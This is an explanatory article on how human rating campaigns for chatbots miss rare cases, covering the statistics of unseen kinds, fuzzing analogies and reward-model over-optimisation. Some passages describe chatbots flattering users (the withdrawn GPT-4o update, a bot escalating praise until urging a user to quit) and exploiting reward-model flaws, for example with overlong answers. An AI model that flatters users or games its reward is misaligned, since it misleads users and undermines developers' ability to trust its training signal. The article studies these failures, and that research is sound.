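# Rare cases that human raters do not anticipate, and the failures they cause in deployed AI models

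## How human judgments shape a model, and where gaps can arise

Companies that build AI chatbots shape them partly through human judgments. They pay people, called raters, to write good answers, label answers as harmful or harmless, or pick the better of two answers. They then train the model on these judgments and test it against them. This work is done in bounded efforts called annotation campaigns, and even a large campaign covers far fewer situations than the finished chatbot will encounter. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. Some of those queries will be unlike anything a rater saw or imagined, and the model will respond badly to some of them.

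### One campaign from start to finish

Most companies don't release the human comparisons they collect. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes some of its own, and Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers these the largest recent public sets. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one of them in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

The team took prompts, the requests that people type, from two public collections of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sampled them to cover a range of languages, topics and difficulty levels. Two models from a pool of 17 language models each answered every prompt. The team removed prompts and answers that looked unsafe.

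The written instructions also required raters to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, any question that needed knowledge of events after July 2024, and any task that called for more than 2,000 words. The rule on sensitive topics applied even to indirect requests, such as a novelist's question about a hero who builds a makeshift bomb.

More than 6,400 raters took part. Three to five of them judged each pair of answers, on a scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. In longer conversations, they judged only the last answer. The team then kept the three ratings closest to each other and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. That left 40,476 comparisons.

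The next step turns comparisons into scores. A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

This is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives 0.82, so about 82 raters in 100 should prefer A. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 also give 0.82, because comparisons carry information only about differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each comparison, the model's penalty is minus the logarithm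 of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. Here the penalty is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model until the average penalty is small.

The fitted reward model gives a score to any text, and the score does not show whether raters ever compared anything similar. The model can also track the wrong feature. When Wang and colleagues gave one of their reward models a sound answer and a faulty one, both concise, it scored the sound one higher 84.6% of the time. When the faulty answer was long-winded, the figure fell to 59.8%.

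The last stage trains the chatbot itself. The chatbot answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Liu and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as the average score minus a penalty for how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those it had at the start of this stage. Without the penalty, training can settle on answers that score well only because the reward model is flawed. The average covers only the prompts used in training, so a kind of request that makes up one prompt in ten thousand has almost no effect on it, and a kind that is missing has none.

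This training raised the score of a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult real requests. On another test, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in four of five categories but trailed it in data analysis, 52.5 to 57.3. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that their data included too few data analysis tasks.

Rating campaigns end when money and time run out. According to Lambert, a typical contract delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks, and the first batches are used largely for calibration. Companies then run further rounds. They also use language models for part of the rating, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. AI raters don't close gaps by themselves, because they also work from written rules and a limited set of prompts.

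### Long tails, edge cases, coverage gaps and mismatches

Chatbot use has a long tail of situations that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share. The coding part of the NVIDIA data also has a long tail. Python accounts for 38.2% of it, and twelve smaller languages, none above 5.5%, add up to 38.5%. The smallest is Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer's operating system, with 1.0%, or roughly ninety comparisons.

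An edge case is a rare or extreme situation in which normally acceptable behaviour may fail. The term comes from engineering and is common in work on driverless cars. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) lists heavy snow, thick fog and abrupt lane changes as edge cases.

A coverage gap is a kind of situation that occurs in deployment but that the campaign's examples, instructions or tests do not address. Thick fog is an edge case for any car, but it is a coverage gap only for a developer who has no data on fog. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) also defines a "corner case" relative to developers' data, so a situation no longer counts as one after developers add it.

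A deployment mismatch is a difference between the behaviour the rating campaign was meant to produce and what users get. Coverage gaps are one cause of mismatches, but either can occur without the other. A chatbot may handle an uncovered request well because it resembles covered ones, and it may fail on a request that raters reviewed many times.

### Four ways a case escapes

Designers cannot judge every case themselves. One job of raters is to apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers had no time for, a role that Coyne (2026) calls "extension" in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Training then extends the raters' judgments to cases the raters did not judge. A case can be missed at several points in this process.

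The simplest kind of gap arises when nobody sampled a case. Suppose a beekeeper asks a chatbot, in Polish, for a Bash script that deletes old readings from the sensors in the hives. The NVIDIA data contain both Polish prompts and Bash prompts, but Wang and colleagues state that they contain no coding prompts in languages other than English. So a combination of two topics can be missing even when each appears to be covered. A gap can also be deliberate, as with medical advice. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the probability that the next situation is of a kind absent from the sample.

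Raters can also miss a problem in a case they are shown. Suppose a user asks how to store home-made garlic oil, and both answers recommend a jar in the kitchen cupboard. Garlic kept in oil at room temperature can grow the bacterium that causes botulism. A rater who doesn't know this picks the better-written answer, and the comparison enters the data like any other. Adding raters who don't know it either won't help, even though their agreement will be high. Raters can miss problems for reasons other than lack of knowledge, too. Lambert gives the example of sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth, which reflects human weaknesses that designers seldom think to include in the labelling criteria.

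Sometimes raters see a difficulty that their instructions don't settle. Suppose a tenant wants a letter telling the landlord that the boiler broke on Monday, but mentions that it really broke on Thursday. One answer writes the letter as requested, and the other asks about the date. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, told raters to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but here helpfulness and truthfulness conflict. Coyne argues that such wording also leaves raters unsure whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. OpenAI's researchers answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, which helps when a rater notices that a case is odd and asks. NVIDIA's cleaning step removes a pair from the data if raters disagree about it strongly enough, so the data may not cover a case even though someone sampled it.

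Longer rulebooks reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 requests that each force a choice between two reasonable values. The models' answers diverged widely on more than 70,000 of them. Three AI judges then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, which sets out how its models should behave. All five fell short on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of those where OpenAI's own models disagreed most. The judges often interpreted the rules differently from one another. Because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to cause conflict, these percentages don't measure how often ordinary users run into such conflicts. Listing all the rules in a specification also takes work. *Detecting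 Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) reports adding 126 marks to a specification that already had 279 marked passages, to cover principles that had none.

Finally, a series of answers can be faulty even when each answer is fine on its own. For example, a chatbot might praise a man's business plan slightly more warmly in each reply until, by the fortieth message, it is urging him to resign from his job. Raters in the NVIDIA campaign judged the last answer in conversations that averaged three or four earlier turns. The problem can also arise across users. A rater would have no reason to object to a strong password given to one user, but the password is dangerous if thousands of others get the same one. Such faults may become apparent only after release, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

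### Careless labels, disagreement and attacks

A bad answer in deployment can have causes other than a coverage gap. A rater may have clicked the wrong button. Two raters may understand a request for a wedding speech equally well but disagree about whether to include a joke about the groom's former girlfriend. A user may also be deliberately trying to make the chatbot misbehave.

Simple checks help to separate these. A tired rater who sees the same pair again the next morning will often correct the label, while raters who differ over the joke will go on differing. Raters who are told about botulism change their minds together. If the instructions include a line about letters with false dates, the raters converge. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) makes a similar distinction for a task in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another: clearer guidelines can resolve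 disagreement caused by vague ones, but not disagreement between legitimate readings of the same words.

Labels based on careless or half-formed judgments can do a lot of damage even when raters anticipated the relevant cases. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

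Attacks overlap with coverage gaps because an uncovered kind of request is a natural target. Ordinary users encounter a gap only as often as the situation arises in their lives, but an attacker who has found one can send the same request repeatedly, so the request's rarity in normal use offers little protection.

### Rare inputs and rare responses

The beekeeper's request is a rare input. Few people will ever send it, but the chatbot may get it wrong every time. A rare response is an occasional bad answer to a common request that the chatbot nearly always answers well. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can yield many different answers. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a fixed prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. They found many prompts with a small but nonzero probability, including prompts that the model refuses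 on most attempts.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous figure once in every 100,000 answers to a common question about the safe dose of a painkiller. Testers who ask the question 1,000 times have about a 1% chance of seeing the error, while users who ask it a million times should get about ten dangerous answers. The testers may have covered the question thoroughly, and more varied prompts would not help them find the error. They would need to sample the same prompt many more times. Repeated sampling can't expose failures on an unanticipated request, such as the beekeeper's, until someone thinks to test it.

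Jones and colleagues draw a related distinction between two reasons why tests miss failures. One is distribution shift, where the mix of requests in deployment differs from the mix in the test. The other is that, even when the mixes are the same, deployment involves so many more requests that failures appear which the test was too small to include.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

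If its assumptions hold, statistical theory can estimate how much a sample of a given size misses and show what a model may do where human judgments are missing. Studies of raters measure what people notice, overlook or fail to imagine. Researchers need controlled experiments to find out whether a different way of collecting examples improves results. For instance, they can have some people write ordinary examples and others try to make the model fail. Tests of automated search show whether programs can find failures that people missed. Researchers can also use a small test to forecast how often a failure should appear at larger scale, then check the forecast against a larger sample. To measure how often failures reach real users, they need data from real conversations. Case reports on chatbots and driverless cars can show how a particular gap led to a particular failure, but a collection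 of them does not show how often such failures occur.

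## Theory: how much a finite sample leaves unseen

The simplest statistical model treats each prompt in a campaign as an independent random draw from real use. The chance that the campaign includes the beekeeper's request then depends only on how common such requests are and how many prompts the campaign contains. Real campaigns differ from this model in important ways, but it shows how large the gaps would be even with ideal sampling.

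### The chance of missing one kind of request

Let p be the frequency of one kind of request, meaning its share of all conversations. A randomly chosen prompt is of some other kind with probability 1 − p. Because the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that all n prompts are of other kinds is

(1 − p)^n

For small p this is very close to e^(−np), where np is the average number of times the kind appears in the sample. A one-in-100,000 request appears on average 0.5 times in a campaign of 50,000 prompts, so the campaign misses it with probability e^(−0.5), or 61%. For a one-in-a-million request, the probability is 95%. The last column of the table gives the traffic of a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

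| Frequency of the request | Chance that 50,000 prompts miss it | Chance that 1 million prompts miss it | Occurrences per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | practically zero | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 61% | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 95% | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.5% | 90% | 10 |

To have a 95% chance of including a one-in-a-million request even once, a campaign would need about three million prompts.

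Missing one kind of request hardly matters to a company, but a long tail contains many kinds. Suppose 10,000 kinds of request, each with a frequency of one in a million, together make up 1% of use. A campaign of 50,000 prompts will contain about 490 of them and miss the rest. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, does a similar calculation for a population of equally common kinds and warns that new kinds turn up quickly at first and then more slowly, but the slowdown doesn't mean that few remain.

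### No failures in n trials

The same formula, read backwards, gives what statisticians call the rule of three. Suppose testers run n random prompts, check every answer and find no failures. The failure rate may still be above zero. To find a 95% upper limit, look for the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

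After 1,000 clean trials, the upper limit is 0.3%. After 50,000 it is 0.006%, which would still allow up to 6,000 failures a day in 100 million daily conversations. The true rate may be far lower. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one such test in twenty would come out clean.

The rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure they see. If they catch only a fraction q of failures, the limit rises to 3/(qn). For example, if raters would spot one in ten pieces of bad advice about garlic oil and they review 50,000 answers without objecting to any, the limit is 0.06%, or 60,000 failures a day.

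### Missing mass

These calculations deal with one kind of request or one failure rate at a time. A developer would also like to know the missing mass, the total frequency of all absent kinds. Nobody has a list of these, but the Good-Turing estimate gets round this by counting the kinds that appear exactly once:

estimated missing mass = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working on it with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and proves that a newer method is better at estimating the frequency of every item in a population, a larger task than estimating the missing mass alone.

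The estimate works because a prompt's kind is missing from the rest of the sample only if it appeared exactly once. The share of such prompts is therefore the share that would have been new to a sample one prompt smaller. A kind with frequency p appears exactly once in n prompts with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so the expected share is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1) over all kinds. The expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^n, because each kind contributes its frequency if it is absent. The two sums differ by at most 1/n.

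Suppose a team sorts 50,000 random prompts into kinds and finds 1,000 kinds with a single prompt each. The estimated missing mass is 1,000/50,000, or 2%. At 100 million conversations a day, about two million would belong to kinds missing from the sample.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the error of this estimate. Whatever the true frequencies, the estimate lies within 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n) of the missing mass with probability at least 1 − γ. For 50,000 prompts and γ = 0.05, that is 2.3 percentage points either way, so the guaranteed range runs from zero to 4.3%. Typical errors are much smaller. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a paper on software testing, cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n, which here means a typical error of less than half a percentage point.

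The estimate counts a kind as seen after one example, but a model may need several to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the idea to the total frequency of situations with fewer examples than a chosen threshold. Good's method can already estimate this total for a threshold of two. Twice the number of kinds seen exactly twice, divided by n, estimates the combined frequency of the kinds seen exactly once. If the team also found 400 kinds with two prompts each, that frequency would be 800/50,000, or 1.6%. Adding the 2% estimated for unseen kinds, about 3.6% of conversations would be of kinds with fewer than two examples.

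### How many new kinds a larger sample would reveal

A company deciding whether to pay for more prompts may want to know how many new kinds they would bring. The best-known version of this problem concerns butterflies, and Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, use it to introduce the method. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, in a table that ran to 15 captures. Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and a colleague, G. H. Toulmin, later improved Fisher's answer to a strikingly simple sum:

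118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

If the second sample is t times the size of the first, the general formula is

new kinds ≈ t × (seen once) − t² × (seen twice) + t³ × (seen three times) − …

The alternating signs come from a power series. If a species turns up λ times on average in the first sample, it is absent from that sample with probability e^(−λ) and present in the second with probability 1 − e^(−tλ), which expands to tλ − (tλ)²/2 + …. Multiplying the two probabilities gives t times λe^(−λ), minus t² times λ²e^(−λ)/2, and so on. Here λe^(−λ) is the chance of catching the species exactly once in the first sample, and λ²e^(−λ)/2 is the chance of catching it exactly twice. Summing these chances over all species gives the expected numbers in Corbet's table.

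With 1,000 kinds seen once and 400 seen twice, the team in the earlier example could expect to find about 96 new kinds in 5,000 further prompts (0.1 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 400). The remaining terms are tiny.

The formula works well as long as the new sample is no larger than the old one. Beyond that, the terms with high powers of t dominate the result. For a four-year return trip, t is 2, and the formula multiplies the number of species caught 15 times by 2^15, or 32,768. For Corbet's table, it predicts 8,388 new species, although the table contains only 435. Without the last column, which holds six species, the prediction is minus 188,220.

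Orlitsky and colleagues cut the series off at a random point and average over the possible cut-offs, so that the errors partly cancel. They prove that this keeps the estimate usable up to a value of t proportional to the logarithm of n, and that no method can do better for every possible population. The natural logarithm of 50,000 is about 11, while one day of traffic on the hypothetical chatbot is 2,000 times as large as the sample.

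Extrapolating that far requires an extra assumption. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) follows earlier work in assuming a power law, under which the number of kinds discovered grows as a fixed power of the sample size. He estimates that power as the share of observed kinds that appear exactly once. If the share is a quarter, doubling the sample multiplies the number of kinds discovered by 2^0.25, or about 1.19. Corbet had already noticed that this share seemed to stay constant as his collection grew. But a company can't confirm from its sample of chatbot requests that the pattern continues among kinds rarer than any it has seen.

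### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs other software on millions of automatically generated inputs to find errors. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and its path through the code corresponds to the animal's species. An input that crashes the software belongs to a species of its own.

In one test, a fuzzer named AFL ran for a week on a library that many browsers use to read JPEG images, and the library never crashed. After 12 hours AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore 7 in a million, or about one new path per 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours only 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the estimate had dropped to 0.8 in a million, or one new path per 1.3 million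 inputs.

If no input has caused a crash so far, every crashing species is still undiscovered, so the combined probability of the crashing species can't exceed the missing mass. Böhme therefore treats the estimate of the missing mass as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

This bound is loose. With no crashes in 63.6 million independent inputs, the rule of three would put the crash rate below about 5 in 100 million, roughly 150 times lower. The count of rare paths is more useful as a measure of how much behaviour the tests haven't reached, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether an output was right. This matters for chatbots, where sorting prompts into kinds may be much cheaper than having experts check every answer.

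*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) addresses an old objection to all such extrapolation, taken from the computer scientist John Rushby. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical behaviour is continuous. Software can respond quite differently to two nearly identical inputs, so a test provides information only about the states it reached. It is also easy to write a program with a branch that almost never runs. Böhme replies that the estimates don't assume continuity, and that typical programs don't look like these counterexamples.

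*STADS* reports an empirical test of the second reply. Böhme ran ten 100-hour fuzzing campaigns on each of six programs. The estimated total number of paths came within 10% of the reference value in the first 12 hours for four programs, and in 48 hours for the other two. The reference value was an estimate made at 100 hours, so the experiment mainly shows that the estimates settle down. A longer run on libxml2, one of the two programs that took 48 hours, gives stronger evidence. At 100 hours the fuzzer had found 7,656 paths on average, an estimated 66% of the total. By 800 hours it had found 10,846, so the low estimate of completeness at 100 hours was justified.

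All of this holds only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. If it has a size limit, it will never produce larger inputs, so errors in them do not affect the counts. Some file formats begin with a fixed code, and the fuzzer cannot reach much of the program until it happens to produce that code. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rain forests that skips Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. Likewise, counting rare kinds within the NVIDIA data would not reveal that Polish coding prompts are missing.

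### Fifteen answers to one question

Missing mass can also describe a model's rare responses if a tester repeats the same prompt and groups the answers by meaning, though such samples are often small. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answered the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" fifteen times. The answers form six clusters: Saudi Arabia appeared eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three clusters appeared only once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/15, or 20%. The true missing mass in the example is 21%, because the researchers assumed 21 further unseen answers with a probability of 1% each.

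The close match is partly luck. If the one mention of Iraq had been Saudi Arabia instead, only two clusters would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would have been 13%. If one of the two mentions of Iran had been Norway instead, Norway and Iran would each have appeared once, and the estimate would have been 33%. In a sample of 50,000, swapping one prompt can change the estimate by at most 0.004 percentage points.

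Vipulanandan and colleagues call this sensitivity fragility. They correct for it by pulling the estimate towards 50%, and they pull harder when kinds seen once make up more of the observed probability. In the example, this moves the estimate from 20.0% to 20.4%. They report more stable results than several older methods gave in 360 experiments on artificial populations and on word counts from Shakespeare and Google. However, the correction barely improves on plain Good-Turing for estimating missing mass. In one set of trials, an item's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank. With samples of 25, a cautious measure of error (roughly the average error plus two standard deviations) was 0.272 for Good-Turing and 0.271 for the corrected version. With samples of 1,000 the figures were 0.031 and 0.032, so a larger sample reduced the error far more than the correction did.

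### What counts as one kind

In fuzzing, a tool identifies the path automatically. For chatbot requests, people or a labelling model must group the prompts into kinds, and the estimate depends heavily on the grouping. If a team sorts its 50,000 prompts into broad topics such as coding and health, no topic appears exactly once and the estimated missing mass is zero. If the team treats every distinct wording as a separate kind, nearly every kind appears once and the estimate approaches 100%.

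A sensible division falls somewhere in between. Ideally, it would group requests that the model handles in the same way, but testing is partly meant to find out which requests those are. The beekeeper's request looks covered if "Polish" and "Bash" are separate labels, but not if the label is "Polish request for a Bash script". Classification is difficult even for biologists. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomic experts, shown two images of bumblebees, correctly judged whether they belonged to the same species in only 60% of cases.

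### Where the prompts come from

Prompts may not be independent. One user may send twenty versions of the same request, and a news event may lead thousands of people to ask the same thing on the same day. Suppose each of 1,000 users has a different problem and asks about it twice. No problem appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, even though each new user is likely to bring a new problem. Counting the users who raise each problem, instead of the prompts about it, removes the error in this case.

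Eriksson generalises that remedy. Butterflies caught on the same day tend to come from the same place, so he treats each day's catch as a single set, independent of the other days' catches. His guarantees hold only if the size of each set is limited. He shows why with an example in which all the animals live in a single cave, so an explorer discovers either every species or none, and no estimate based on earlier catches can help.

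Testers who learn as they go violate the assumption in another way. AFL keeps any input that opens a new path and generates variations on it, so its chance of finding neighbouring paths rises during the run. In the JPEG test, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 shortly before the sixth hour, and then it jumped. Until the jump, the estimates had greatly overstated how complete the campaign was. Red teamers who find a weakness and then try variations on it sample in much the same way.

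The most important condition for annotation campaigns is that prompts come from real use, in the proportions in which users send them. The NVIDIA team started with real conversations but then selected and filtered them, so even a perfect estimate would describe only the filtered collection. A developer couldn't use it to estimate how often users ask about medicines. Prompts that raters invent are even further from a random sample, because a rater who has never thought about beehives won't write the beekeeper's request, and no one could tell from the counts that it is missing.

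Deliberate selection can still be a good way to build training data, because a team that seeks out rare kinds of prompts will cover more of them for the same money. But the share of each kind in the collection then no longer reflects its share of use, so the estimate of missing mass is no longer valid. At the extreme, a team that keeps only one prompt of each kind gets an estimate of 100%. For the same reason, Böhme excludes fuzzers that are built to take a new path with every input. A developer who wants both broad training data and a sound estimate therefore needs a separate random sample of real conversations, and a fresh one when use changes.

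### Frequency and harm

Whether a chatbot fails in an unseen kind of conversation depends on how it generalises from other examples, which is the subject of Vitaly Feldman's theory of the long tail. Missing mass does not measure how often the chatbot fails in these conversations or how bad a failure would be.

Suppose a sample lacks two kinds of request. Questions about the rules of an obscure card game occur once in 100,000 conversations, and the chatbot gets the rules wrong. Questions from parents about the dose of a medicine for a baby occur once in ten million, and the chatbot gives the wrong dose. The card game questions contribute a hundred times as much to the missing mass. To compare expected harm, a developer would have to multiply each kind's frequency by the chance that the chatbot fails and by the damage a failure does, but all three numbers are unknown for kinds that nobody has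 seen.

The rule of three has the same limitation if testers record only whether an answer failed. A test of 50,000 prompts with no failures puts the same upper limit of 0.006% on the rate of spelling mistakes and the rate of fatal advice, though a company might accept that rate only for spelling mistakes. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme suggests that researchers interested in behaviour that is both rare and extreme should borrow from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. Jones and colleagues take a similar approach in their forecasts, which extrapolate risk scores from a small test. Such methods need a numerical score for each case in the sample, and their predictions depend on which cases it includes.

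## Theory: what a model does where it has no human judgments

How a model generalises to cases without labels depends on what it learned from the cases raters judged, and very different rules can fit the same judgments.

### Two reward models that fit the same labels

Suppose raters compare answers to questions about storing food. By chance, every pair contains one answer that gives safe advice and cites a source, and one that gives unsafe advice and cites nothing. About 88% of raters prefer the safe, sourced answer. A simple reward model might add u points for safe advice and v points for citing a source.

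In every labelled pair, the two scores then differ by u + v. The logistic function turns a difference of 2 into a probability of 0.88, so all weights u and v that add up to 2 fit the labels equally well.

Suppose a user asks where to store garlic oil. One answer correctly recommends the fridge but cites no source. The other recommends the kitchen cupboard and links to a recipe site.

| Reward model | u (safe) | v (source) | Predicted preference for the better answer in labelled pairs | Predicted preference for the fridge answer |
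|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| B | 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |

More comparisons of the same kind would only give the equation u + v = 2 again, and all three models would get the same result on a test of similar pairs. The developer needs comparisons in which the two features do not occur together. If 88% of raters prefer the fridge answer, then u − v = 2, and only model A fits both equations.

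D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, also use the analogy of a system with too few equations. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They retrained models for photographs, medical images, text and health records, changing only arbitrary settings such as the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. The retrained models did about equally well on ordinary tests, but in every application they differed on stress tests, which check how a model handles specially chosen inputs.

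D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault in the data that misleads every model in the same way. They cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the test data, so any well-trained model would have used them, and retraining would have produced the same fault. Underspecified models fail in different ways, so a developer can look for the problem without new labels by training several copies and checking where they disagree.

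Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could give very different scores once developers used them to train a chatbot. Training a chatbot to score higher on one reward model sometimes did not raise its score from another reward model trained on the same comparisons.

Combining several reward models into an ensemble helped, especially when the underlying language models were trained from the start with different random seeds. In the food example, models A and B would disagree about garlic oil, which would warn the developer, but five copies of model B would agree on the wrong answer. Eisenstein and colleagues saw these shared errors survive in their ensembles, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why averaging removes only independent errors.

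### When a kind of case has a single example

There can also be too few labels to show whether an unusual case is worth learning from. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, analyses this for classification, where a model assigns each input to a category. He divides the data into kinds and assumes that, for many of them, the model can't work out the right label without at least one example of that kind.

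Suppose one kind of example appears only once in a sample of n. Its frequency may be around 1/n, in which case many future inputs will be of that kind, or it may be an outlier that will hardly ever come up again. A model can't tell which from one example. Memorising the label improves accuracy on the whole kind if the kind is moderately rare, and does almost no harm if the example is an outlier. The best policy is therefore to memorise the labels of all such examples, including some mislabelled ones that look just like rare cases.

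Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, with each kind's frequency inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are each the only example of their kind in the data, and a kind seen once has an average frequency of 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples. A model that guesses among ten categories for the kinds it has seen once is wrong nine times in ten and loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9). That loss is large compared with the best possible model's error rate of about 15%.

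Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They measured memorisation as the chance that a model labels a training image correctly if it trained on that image, minus the chance if it didn't. To estimate this, they trained 2,000 models on random 70% portions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so that about 600 models trained without any given image. Retraining a model without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs.

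About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6 points. Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorised images that each raised accuracy on a single test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found at least one for 1,462 test images, and exactly one for 1,298 of those. In most of the pairs, the training image and the test image looked alike.

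So single examples can matter a great deal, but only for some cases. The 1,462 images were 2.9% of the test set. The experiment also used photographs with fixed categories, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for comparisons between chatbot answers.

If the effect does carry over, a single comparison about garlic oil could improve many later answers if the rater judges it correctly, or worsen them if the rater clicks carelessly. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise existing theory for grouping rare but valid examples with errors. Developers can ask more people about an odd example before training on it, a remedy that Feldman's model leaves out.

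### How optimisation magnifies errors

Using a reward model to choose between answers makes its errors matter more. In best-of-n selection, a chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning also favours high-scoring answers. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Suppose the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1, and each score equals the quality plus a random error. For 90% of answers, raters have judged many similar ones, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. For the other 10%, raters have judged few similar ones, and the error has a standard deviation of 2. If quality and error are normally distributed, only 0.4% of answers in the first group score above 3, compared with 9% in the second. The second group therefore makes up nearly three-quarters of the answers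 that score above 3.

These high scores also mean less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the expected quality in this situation:

expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

A well-covered answer with a score of 3 has an expected quality of 2.4, and a thinly covered one has 0.6.

According to this formula, a higher score still means a better answer on average. The experiments by Gao and colleagues had a worse outcome. They used a large reward model as a simulated rater, trained smaller ones on 90,000 of its judgments, and then selected answers with the smaller models. As selection became stronger, the simulated rater's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed

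true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities of answers have moved from their starting point. The constants α and β are fitted to the data. The score peaks when d reaches α/(2β). Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout the labelled data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Strong selection then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen trained chatbots do this in other experiments. They also note that their set-up treats the simulated rater as always right. The experiment therefore leaves out raters' own mistakes, such as missing the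 danger in garlic oil.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, labels carry no information about answers outside the labelled set. Applied to a prompt with m relevant comparisons, their upper limit is

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2m))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. If K is large enough not to matter, a prompt with no relevant comparisons can't improve at all. With one, the limit is 1.5σ. With a hundred it is 3.3σ, and with two hundred 3.5σ. The first few comparisons for an uncovered kind of request are therefore worth far more than another hundred for a familiar one. Letting the chatbot move further than the labels support adds nothing to the limit and risks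 over-optimisation.

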